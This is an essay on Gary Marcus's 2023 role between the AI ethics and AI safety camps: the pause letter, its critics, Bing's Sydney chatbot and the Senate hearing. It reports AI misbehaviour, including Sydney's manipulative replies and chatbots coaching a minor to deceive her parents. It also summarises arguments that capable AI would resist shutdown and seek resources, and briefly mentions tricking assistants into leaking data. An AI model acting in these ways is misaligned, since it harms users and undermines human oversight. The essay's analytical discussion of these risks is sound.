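# Gary Marcus between AI ethics and AI safety in 2023

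## Gary Marcus and the two camps before the pause letter

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, author and company founder. Since the 1990s he has argued that neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots, are too unreliable to be the sole basis of artificial intelligence. In 2023 he moved from that scientific argument into politics. In March he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models. In May he testified to the US Senate beside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Two weeks later he did not sign a widely supported statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Throughout, he urged people who worry about AI's current harms and people who worry about its possible future harms to work together, although the two groups had been on bad terms since well before he tried.

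### AI ethics and AI safety

The AI ethics community worries mainly about harms AI does now, such as bias, exploitation of workers, loss of privacy and concentrated corporate power. Two of its best-known voices in early 2023 were the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. With two co-authors, they had published a much-cited 2021 paper that described large language models (LLMs) as "stochastic parrots". LLMs, such as GPT-4, learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In the co-authors' view, an LLM strings likely words together without understanding them.

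The AI safety community worries mainly about keeping advanced AI under control, and many of its members consider human extinction possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote its standard books. In the week of the pause letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the community's most alarmed voice, wrote in Time that stopping the danger might require bombing a rogue data centre, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported.

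In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) sets out the reasoning behind such fears. He argues that people may fairly soon be able to build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. Unless its developers take great care over its goals, those goals may have little to do with human welfare. This last step rests on two ideas. Almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so intelligence alone does not make a machine benevolent, and almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources. The weak point of the argument in early 2023 was its timing. Häggström recounts that the most respected estimate from 2020 had put the breakthrough about three decades away, and that many forecasts have since fallen to under ten years.

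In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave at OpenAI to work on safety, told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this exaggerates the hostility, though less than he would like. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists each side's complaints. People in AI ethics complained that predictions of catastrophe rested on hype and on probabilities nobody could justify. They saw a narrow, affluent, mostly white and male group passing off its own priorities as humanity's. They also thought that talk of extinction drew money and regulators away from people AI was already hurting, and that it helped the companies by making their products sound all-powerful. People in AI safety replied that their critics dismissed loss of control with insults, such as calling LLMs "spicy autocorrect",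 instead of arguments. Some of them saw work on bias alone as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

There is little evidence on whether one cause takes attention and funding from the other. Häggström, whose own sympathies lie with AI safety, cites two early studies. One found that several measures of attention and funding for AI ethics rose over the rest of 2023 after that spring's extinction warnings. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about safety concerns became more supportive of tackling present harms. Interest in everything to do with AI was climbing in 2023, so the first result does not show that the warnings helped AI ethics, though it does make it hard to be sure that they hurt it. Häggström also found that demands to be quiet came mostly from the AI ethics camp and were directed at the AI safety camp.

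Bristow and colleagues argue against the stereotype of the two camps, in which AI ethics sees social problems, dismisses the hype and holds developers responsible, while AI safety sees a technical problem, believes the hype and thinks competition will largely decide the outcome. They accept that there is a real disagreement behind the stereotype. People in AI safety generally expect that someone will eventually build autonomous systems beyond anyone's control, while people in AI ethics think this very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to prioritize the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to put those who are worst off first.

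But Bristow and colleagues also find that both groups blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, distrust the companies' promises and support many of the same rules. On other questions, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work or whether companies should release their models openly, opinions don't follow the split between the groups. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson divided AI safety itself into an "Orthodox" wing, which expected a few elite engineers to decide humanity's fate within a decade or two, and a "Reform" wing, which by then included much of the field. In a July 2023 post excerpted by OODA Loop, Bender objected to journalists' talk of a "schism" between the two camps as ahistorical, and described one of the supposed sides as people making noise about fantasies.

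Among other remedies, Bristow and colleagues propose the "surprising validator", a person who publicly acknowledges when the other side is right or their own side is wrong. Marcus was a plausible candidate because his scientific views put him near one camp and his later alarm brought him closer to the other.

### Marcus's case against relying on neural networks

TU Wien lists Marcus as an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and the founder of two AI companies, one of which Uber bought. His criticism of neural networks began with research on English verbs. In *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), a Carnegie Council podcast interview, he recalled working with the psychologist Steven Pinker in the early 1990s on why children say things like "breaked". Other researchers had built small neural networks to explain such errors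 without an explicit rule like "add -ed". Marcus compared the networks with data from children and found only a rough match.

He explained this by distinguishing interpolation from extrapolation. A network works well on new cases that are close to its training examples and badly on those that are far from them. People can do better because they can apply an abstract rule to something they have never encountered. In an experiment he published in 1999, infants listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with a fixed pattern, like "la la ta". They could then tell whether sentences made of new syllables kept or broke the pattern, which the networks of the time could not do.

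He explained this by arguing that minds manipulate symbols, much as algebra does, where the rule x = y + 2 works for every y, familiar or not. He made that case in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*. In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), he said the book had also predicted hallucination, chatbots' tendency to present invented statements as fact.

By 2022 the argument had moved to LLMs. Researchers at OpenAI had found that language models improved steadily as they grew and took in more data, and many people in the industry concluded that further scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Marcus disagreed in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), published in Nautilus. He wrote that the models had become better at predicting words, which is different from comprehending them, and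 that the "scaling laws" were observed trends that could stop at any time. He cited work from Google in which larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had also given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into cranberry juice; in the model's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus wanted hybrid systems that used neural networks to recognise patterns and symbols to reason. His favourite evidence was a 2021 contest in which a purely symbolic program beat the best neural entries by three to one at NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map for every game.

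Some of this has aged badly. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson (2026) joked about the old label in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

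Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it amounted to AGI. He pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that Lean is a symbolic system of a kind that fields such as medicine do not have. A month earlier, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, had allowed that the model behind another set of proofs might be a real step towards AGI or a special-purpose success. He has a point about checking, and it bears on how far such results will extend to other work. It does less to defend his 2022 essay, which described language models as unable to reason about a glass of juice, because a language model produced the steps of this proof and Lean checked them.

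In early 2023, though, Marcus was clearly closer to AI ethics. He had quoted the phrase "stochastic parrots" with approval, and in the Carnegie Council interview he had doubted whether AI had so far done more good than harm. He was an awkward ally for people who feared superintelligence. Their case for urgency depended on very capable machines arriving soon, and many of them expected those machines to grow out of LLMs, which Marcus thought were the wrong approach. An alliance was possible because he treated how close AGI is and how dangerous current AI is as separate questions, a distinction he drew for TechCrunch in May 2023. A stupid system can still do damage if people give it enough power, an idea he later developed into his own account of AI risk.

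### Sydney

Marcus's priorities changed because of Microsoft's launch, on 7 February 2023, of a new version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot, internally named Sydney. Within days Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had a two-hour conversation with the chatbot, whose replies included declarations of love and advice to leave his wife. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that the exchange left Roose "deeply unsettled".

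Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had already complained about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum the previous November, quoting a reply that read "you are irrelevant and doomed". The magazine could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020.

Marcus expected Microsoft to withdraw Sydney because it had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay. Microsoft released Tay in 2016, and users soon provoked it into racist abuse. The company took it down after 16 hours, according to the timeline in Marcus's *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (in later interviews he says 12). Microsoft kept Sydney online, limited the length of conversations and declared the problem solved, but Marcus maintained that users could still easily get the system to produce misinformation.

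The two cases differ more than he allows. Tay posted its abuse in public, whereas Sydney's strangest replies to Roose came late in a long private conversation, a problem that limiting conversation length does address. His account of Microsoft's motive is harder to dismiss. ChatGPT had become hugely popular, and Microsoft saw a chance to take search business from Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that he wanted to make Google "dance".

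In April Marcus wrote that his worry had risen from 6 to 9 on a ten-point scale over the past year. He noted that some people feared a future superintelligence, but his own fear had "more to do with recent observations about people". He no longer believed that the large companies were learning to be careful.

Marcus made his first proposal before the pause letter. In *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, an essay of February 2023, he and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, rejected both leaving the companies alone and banning AI research outright. They wanted governments to let research continue under rules while halting large-scale deployment, such as the release of an open-ended chatbot to hundreds of millions of people. Their model was medicine, where a drug goes through small trials, then larger ones, and reaches the public only after a regulator has accepted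 the evidence. Marcus later summarized the plan as phased release with safety cases, which are developers' documented arguments, checked by outsiders, that a system is safe enough to release. He and Rempel Garner also borrowed the term "AI alignment" from AI safety, but they used it to mean any safeguard that keeps AI from harming people, which covers most of what people in AI ethics want as well.

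### What the pause letter asked for

The letter Marcus would later sign came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023). Its staff wrote the letter after consulting Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several non-profits.

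The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. Governments should impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Other AI development could continue, with more effort to make existing systems accurate, transparent and trustworthy.

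They posed the risks as four questions, asking whether people should let machines swamp public debate with propaganda and falsehood, automate every job, build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace humans, and risk "loss of control of our civilization". Propaganda and jobs were already everyday concerns, while the other two questions came from AI safety. The footnotes drew on both literatures, listing the stochastic parrots paper directly above Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Yet the body of the letter contained nothing about bias, discrimination or the treatment of workers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged discrimination, bias and effects on labour in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), two days after the letter became public, but the quarrel had started by then.

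The same FAQ proposed using the total computation that goes into training a model to measure "more powerful than GPT-4", which the letter had left undefined. It also allowed products already on the market to stay there, so the pause would not have affected Sydney, the system that had alarmed Marcus in the first place. Marcus signed the letter even though he and Rempel Garner had wanted to restrict release and leave research alone, while the Institute wanted to restrict the training of new models without touching existing releases.

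| Date in 2023 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7 February | Microsoft presents the new Bing, with the Sydney chatbot |
| Mid-February | Roose publishes his conversation with Sydney |
| Late February | Marcus and Rempel Garner propose a pause on mass deployment |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 29 March | The pause letter, dated 22 March, is public; Marcus is among the signatories |
| 31 March | The Future of Life Institute answers objections in its FAQ |
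| April | Marcus puts his worry at 9 out of 10 |
| 16 May | Marcus testifies to the US Senate beside Altman |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, publishes its one-sentence statement on extinction; Marcus does not sign |
| June | The editors of Nature call for less talk of AI doomsday and more attention to present risks |

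## Signing the pause letter and asking the two camps to cooperate

By the time Marcus saw the pause letter, its text was final and about 30 prominent people had signed it. He announced his own signature on the day it became public. He wrote that he had "no hand in drafting it" and asked how anyone would know whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, since OpenAI had published no details of that model's architecture or training data. But he supported the spirit of the letter, which he took to be caution until people better understood the risks and benefits.

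Marcus explained his reasons more fully in an April essay, *I am not afraid of robots*. He conceded that the letter was "too hypey" about how soon AGI would arrive, that there was no obvious way to make companies comply, and that China might carry on regardless. He would have preferred the limits on mass deployment that he and Rempel Garner had proposed, and he didn't think a moratorium had a realistic chance. He signed because he wanted people to speak up together, and because he saw the beginnings of a coalition.

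Marcus was encouraged to see that Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed. He had clashed with Bengio in a heated public debate in 2019, but thought Bengio was as focused on current AI as he was. Wozniak seemed to have no particular financial stake. Elon Musk, with whom Marcus also often disagreed, had signed too. Marcus contrasted this group with an "echo chamber" of friends like the software architect Grady Booch, with whom he reckoned he was 97% aligned. So he played down his objections and did not push his own plan.

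By signing the letter, Marcus put his name to claims he had spent years disputing. The letter described current systems as becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's own report on GPT-4. The list of signatories didn't show his reservations, but he explained them on Twitter. VentureBeat reported him as saying that he was still a sceptic who thought LLMs "shallow, and not close to AGI", but that they could do real damage and he "didn't let perfect be the enemy of the good".

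### Who signed, and how many

Many early attacks were aimed at the letter's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, and its most famous signatory, Musk. Soon after signing, Marcus replied in *The Open Letter Controversy* that people should judge the letter by its text. He wrote that most signatories had nothing to do with the institute, and that many worried at least as much about short-term risks as about long-term ones.

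In Communications of the ACM, Isabella Struckman, a student at MIT, and Sofie Kupiec, a recent graduate, reported on interviews and questionnaires with 37 signatories. Many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and existential risk was not their main concern. All 37 thought companies were deploying advanced AI too fast. They talked about misinformation, job losses and the influence of large technology companies, and some raised the working conditions of the people who label training data, a standard subject in AI ethics. A sample of 37 can't represent tens of thousands of signatories, but it is enough to show that signing the letter did not make someone a member of the AI safety camp.

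Marcus gave two different figures for the number of signatories. In the April essay he put it at over 50,000 and complained that "a few loud voices" had overshadowed them. Struckman and Kupiec also gave 50,000. At the Senate in May he said about 27,000. The Future of Life Institute's count is much closer to the lower figure. It reported more than 30,000 that September, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and its page hosting the letter has since shown 31,810. The larger number may include unverified signatures. The Institute admitted in its FAQ that it had struggled with verification and that pranksters had added people who never signed.

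### What the critics objected to

On 31 March, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell rejected the letter, which had cited their "stochastic parrots" paper. They replied through DAIR, the research institute Gebru had founded. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of "so-called AI" to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

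Axbom (2023) quoted a passage in which the four said they were not surprised that such a letter had come from a "longtermist organization". They associated longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, with dreams of enhanced posthumans colonizing space. They were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed. They agreed with several of the recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

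In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained more pointedly that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and so promoted priorities that benefited the Institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Institute. She called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Like Marcus, she found the GPT-4 threshold unclear.

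The most detailed critique came from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), they agreed that misinformation, jobs and safety were among the main risks of AI, but argued that the drafters had chosen the speculative version of each:

- On misinformation, the drafters feared a flood of machine-made propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that spreading falsehoods is harder than writing them, and that the harm already happening came from people relying on plausible but wrong output. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them.
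- On jobs, they thought the end of all work a distraction from what companies were already doing. Image generators had been built on artists' work without payment, and the workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour.
- On safety, they were less concerned with loss of control than with hackers, who could trick an AI assistant into leaking its owner's personal data. Existing models were already vulnerable.

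Narayanan and Kapoor described the letter as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates a product's power while attacking it. In their view this helped the companies, which came across as makers of "otherworldly tools" and gained an excuse to keep their models secret. They also thought the letter's remedy was wrong. Governments can contain nuclear technology because it is expensive and rare, but LLMs were getting cheaper and many people knew how to build them. They preferred product safety and consumer protection rules tailored to each use.

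In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus complained that most critics had offered no alternative. That was unfair to the best-known ones. DAIR had made proposals, as had Narayanan and Kapoor. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI and ethics in Berlin, called for regulation and audits and pointed out that the European Union was already far along with a law.

Bender disagreed about the risks themselves, not only the remedy. "The risks and harms have never been about 'too powerful AI'", she wrote on Twitter, listing instead concentrated power, systems of oppression, and damage to the information and natural environments. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American that August, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna named wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat. Her objection to the word "schism"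 fits with this view, since someone who thinks one camp is occupied with fantasies has no reason to want the two to cooperate.

### The appeal in the April essay

In his essay, Marcus first expressed fear, then quickly turned to blame. He saw "self-interest on all sides, and not just the corporate players", at a time when he thought everyone needed to act together. He thought it was obvious what they should do. He quoted the letter's request that developers make today's systems more trustworthy, and wrote that "no sane person" should have opposed it.

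Marcus wrote that a lot of "self proclaimed AI ethicists" had instead decided to "dump on the letter". He compared the result to the 1968 Democratic convention, where the party's infighting helped Richard Nixon win the presidency. This time, he argued, the winners would be the technology libertarians who wanted no regulation at all, whom he also criticized harshly.

His main example was DAIR, whose statement he accused of going "for blood rather than seeking common ground". He called its conclusion reasonable and its concern with exploitative practices "very legitimate and important". But he detected "imperialism" in making that concern *the* focus instead of *a* focus, which left out mass misinformation and cybercrime. He was also sure that Gebru and Bender, after everything they had said about LLMs, could not want anyone to build GPT-5, and he thought they had wasted a chance to say so.

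Marcus is right that they shared an opponent, but he understated how much common ground the statement already contained. The four had named the recommendations they supported, and DAIR asks for transparency, accountability and better treatment of workers in its summary. Marcus wanted these things too.

Marcus proposed "reining in errant software" as the common cause. That goal covers much of what both camps want, such as audits and liability for harm, but less of what is on Bender's list. A face recognition system that never made mistakes would prevent some wrongful arrests, but it would also make mass surveillance more effective. Marcus was largely concerned that the software was unreliable, while many of his critics worried at least as much about who owned it and what they used it for.

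### Cancer and car accidents

The essay ends with the analogy that people can't stop studying cancer because others die in car accidents, or the reverse. Marcus would not want to live in a world where cancer researchers belittled people who work on car safety, and he thought the same thing was happening in AI.

This is a good answer to anyone who says that only one kind of risk deserves work, but it assumes that both risks are real, as cancer and car crashes plainly are. The two camps disagreed about that, and Häggström calls it a core issue. He writes that if the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker is right that existential risk is a "ghost story", there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere, and if she is wrong, efforts to silence AI safety are misguided. He complains that AI ethicists rarely explain why they think the risk is negligible. Marcus could not settle this for them, since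 he too doubted that AGI was close.

The analogy also leaves out scarcity. Cancer research and road safety have separate experts, agencies and budgets, and even so governments have to choose how much to give each. In the spring of 2023 the two AI camps wanted the attention of the same journalists and few legislators. Häggström points out that this still doesn't make it a zero-sum contest. Whether AI ethics gains or loses from warnings about extinction is an empirical question. If the warnings bring ten extra hours of congressional time to AI and AI safety takes seven, AI ethics gains three. If they bring only five extra hours and safety still takes seven, ethics loses two.

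Hoes and Gilardi (2025) later tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three preregistered online studies, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. A control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both studies that used it. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

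In the second study, with 3,000 people, one result favoured the critics. Those who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third study, with 4,800 people, those who read about catastrophe rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Reading a few headlines once online is also very different from following months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that they leave open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Narayanan and Kapoor were mostly complaining about these effects when they wrote that "sci-fi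 worries" had diverted resources.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the institutional version of the argument. They divided it into claims about investment, the influence of technology executives, corporate messaging and legislation, and found little support for any of them. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They acknowledged some trade-offs, since cleaning biased training data, for example, may do little to prevent a catastrophe. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute. On investment, the paper mainly shows that nobody has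 demonstrated a link, which is weaker than showing there is none.

So the fear of distraction looks overstated on present evidence. The complaint that the letter flattered the companies has held up better. The cancer analogy doesn't answer it, because a warning about cancer doesn't advertise anyone's product. Marcus had admitted the hype and replied only that it did not undermine the need to rein in systems that companies were releasing on an unprecedented scale. Although asking a company to stop work for six months is an odd way to promote it, the companies could ignore the request and still benefit from the flattery, and they did not pause. In September 2023 Marcus told the Institute that there had been "lots of photo opportunities" and not enough action, and that no major company had committed to disclosing its training data.

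### Hinton

Marcus asked AI ethicists to overlook the letter's flaws for the sake of a coalition, as he had. He did not overlook the flaws he saw in DAIR's statement, although he thought its conclusion reasonable. No one can say how many people a gentler essay would have won over, and Gebru and Bender had rejected the letter before he wrote the essay. But he accused them of imperialism in the same essay in which he invited them to collaborate, which made the invitation easy to refuse.

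He had much more success a few weeks later with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and an old scientific opponent. At the start of May, Hinton left Google and began speaking openly about the dangers of AI. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus listed their differences: Hinton hated the symbolic methods Marcus loved, believed that neural networks understand the world, and probably thought AGI was closer. Marcus then wrote that he agreed "with every word" of Hinton's warnings to The New York Times about floods of false content, misuse by bad actors and machines that learn unexpected behaviour.

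In *AI risks, short-term and long*, Marcus recounts that he first sent Hinton a private message of appreciation. When the Daily Mail asked him to comment on Hinton's departure, he tried to set their quarrel aside, emphasized where they now agreed, and showed Hinton what he had written. Hinton replied, and by Marcus's account they still differed on the technical details but agreed that the risks were serious in both the short and the long term, and that independent scientists needed to be part of the discussion.

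Manners only partly explain why Marcus found it easier to agree with Hinton than with Bender. Marcus and Hinton disagreed about how neural networks work, but they could support the same policies without resolving that. His disagreement with Bender was about which dangers were real, which affects what policies to support. Marcus's agreement with Hinton also did little to bring in the AI ethics camp. Hinton said the same year that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention, but that being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat. Häggström quotes the remark as a rare case of someone worried about AI safety ranking the two kinds of risk.

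### Research across the divide

Researchers in the two fields have mostly continued to work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified each paper by whether it matched keywords typical of safety, of ethics or of both, and mapped who had written with whom. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and only 9.5% of the papers matched both sets of keywords. Chains of up to five co-authorships linked 16.9% of the possible pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

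They also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people, because the top 1% of authors are on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure was still 52.9% with the labels shuffled at random, so most of the concentration comes from how academic networks are built. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had work that matched both sets of keywords, which suggests that many active researchers don't belong neatly to either camp.

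Roytburg and Miller do not compare collaboration before and after March 2023, so their figures can't show whether the quarrel over the letter reduced it. Co-authorship is also a demanding test of the cooperation Marcus was asking for, because two people can back the same law without writing a paper together.

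## The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Seven weeks after the pause letter became public, Marcus testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, which was starting a series of hearings on rules for AI. Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified with him. The chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words.

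Senators from both parties regretted leaving social media largely unregulated and did not want to repeat the mistake. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". TechCrunch noted that the senators focused on Altman. Marcus sat between the two executives and told the senators he came as a scientist.

### The harms he chose

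The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that Marcus first warned about misinformation. He said AI would produce "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before", which outsiders would use to sway elections and insiders to manipulate markets. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about local newspapers, he added that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had found about 50 news websites generated by bots. Both the AI ethics and AI safety camps worried about misinformation, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that its volume was the problem.

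Several of his other examples were typical AI ethics concerns. A chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Chatbots could also give dangerous medical advice. One seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide and had never referred that person to human help. Another, available to millions of children, had coached a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on deceiving her parents so she could travel with a 31-year-old man.

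Marcus also warned that chatbots could shape people's opinions without their noticing. Training data affects which views a chatbot favours, and OpenAI had not disclosed what it used for GPT-4. He told Senator Cory Booker that leaving this influence to a few companies risked "a kind of technocracy combined with oligarchy", which reflects the AI ethics concern about concentrated corporate power. Manipulation is also an AI safety concern, and Altman said a model's ability to manipulate people could be a reason to require a licence for it.

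Marcus came closest to the concerns of AI safety when he talked about Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave language models access to the internet and to source code. It had appeared a few weeks after OpenAI let ChatGPT use outside tools. "Auto-GPT frightens me", he said. He was thinking mainly of cybersecurity, and later asked whether people wanted such systems to be able to order equipment or chemicals. He did not suggest that Auto-GPT might escape human control.

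Marcus said little about bias and nothing about the people who label training data, two of the main subjects of AI ethics. But he included both camps' aims in one sentence, saying that people want AI to be transparent, private, unbiased and "above all else, to be safe".

### Review before mass release

Republican senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules they would make as "queen or king for a day". Marcus asked for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new medicines, an agency that could recall products after release, and money for research on making AI trustworthy. He said that safety research had a short-term and a long-term side and that "we need to look at both".

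The review came from his February essay with Rempel Garner. As a warning about weak oversight, Marcus and Rempel Garner had used thalidomide, a drug that reached the public and did great harm. They had also rejected the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's proposal that AI companies simply shut down their research. Marcus filled in the details for Senator Mazie Hirono at the hearing and in written answers four weeks later. As Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, described it, the process would work like this:

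1. A developer who wanted to release a system on a small scale for research would do little more than register it.
2. Before a large release, the developer would submit a safety case explaining why the benefits outweighed the harms.
3. Outside experts would examine the safety case and could demand more data or further safeguards before the developer got a licence.
4. After release, auditors would keep checking for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, and the agency could withdraw the product.

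He wanted similar scrutiny for driverless cars and large fleets of robots. He also wanted companies to use copyrighted work only with permission, and to watermark the output of generative AI so that people could trace harm to whoever was liable for it.

Marcus told Blumenthal that a company might release a system to a million people, or 10 million, but should not release it to 100 million or a billion without review. Suppose a chatbot gives one user in 100,000 advice that injures them. A release to a million people would injure about ten, which might be enough for someone to notice the fault. A release to 100 million would injure about a thousand. A fault that affects one user in 10 million would probably not show up in the smaller release, which is a good reason to keep monitoring after the larger one.

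The number of users is a less reliable measure of risk when a tool can harm people who don't use it. One criminal or propagandist with a capable tool can harm millions. The plan also fits Auto-GPT poorly, because anyone could copy its code, so no company could limit the number of users or recall every copy.

The comparison with medicine is also imperfect. A drug trial usually tests a treatment for a particular condition, whereas people use chatbots for almost anything. Marcus told Hirono that nobody knew how to build a system that understood harm "in the full breadth of its meaning", and he wrote in June that he saw no immediate way to guarantee that chatbots were safe for teenagers. But drug regulators don't demand a guarantee either; they weigh benefits against risks, and Marcus asked for the same standard.

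Marcus proposed a Cabinet-level organization for the United States because he thought the risks were too many and too technical for existing agencies to handle separately. He also wanted an international regulator and an international research centre for AI safety modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, an idea he had first put forward in 2017. He and Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher in computer science at Stanford, had argued for the regulator in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, published in The Economist in April. They listed cybercrime, misinformation and newly designed toxins among the dangers, and mentioned that some people saw a long-term risk to humanity. According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, they wanted a neutral non-profit supported by governments and large companies, and pointed to the organization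 that advises states on civil aviation.

Marcus told Durbin that companies would benefit too, since they would not want to train a separate model for each of 190 countries. He admitted that how to bring those countries together was "over my pay grade". The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* objected to the goal, warning that a government with such powers could monitor how people used AI and punish uses it had not approved.

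### Three plans for regulation

Altman and Montgomery also asked for regulation, but they wanted different things to trigger it.

| | Altman | Montgomery | Marcus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the rules depend on | How capable the model is | What people use it for | How many people will get it |
| What companies must do | Get a licence, pass tests for dangerous capabilities, accept independent audits | Disclose data and performance, assess the impact of high-risk uses, test for bias | Submit a safety case to outside experts, accept audits after release |
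| Who enforces the rules | A new agency | Mainly existing regulators | A new Cabinet-level agency, with an international counterpart |
| What gets lighter treatment | Less capable models, including those of start-ups and open-source developers | Low-risk uses | Research and small releases |

Altman suggested that the law could measure a model's capability by the amount of computing that went into it, as the Future of Life Institute had proposed for the pause. He would have preferred to use tests from AI safety, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers or help create biological agents.

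Montgomery proposed separate rules for each use of AI, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had, and praised the European Union's draft AI Act for taking that approach. Hirono objected that the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud, so regulating by use would be hard. When the Republican Lindsey Graham asked Montgomery whether the country needed a new agency, she said, "I don't think so," but she later told Booker that she could imagine the need for one.

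Altman and Marcus both told Graham that they wanted an agency, but they wanted it to cover different AI systems. Altman told Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI. Marcus wanted the review for chatbots that companies were already releasing, so his plan demanded more of OpenAI in 2023. People who doubted that AGI was coming also had a reason to support his plan.

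### Pressing Altman

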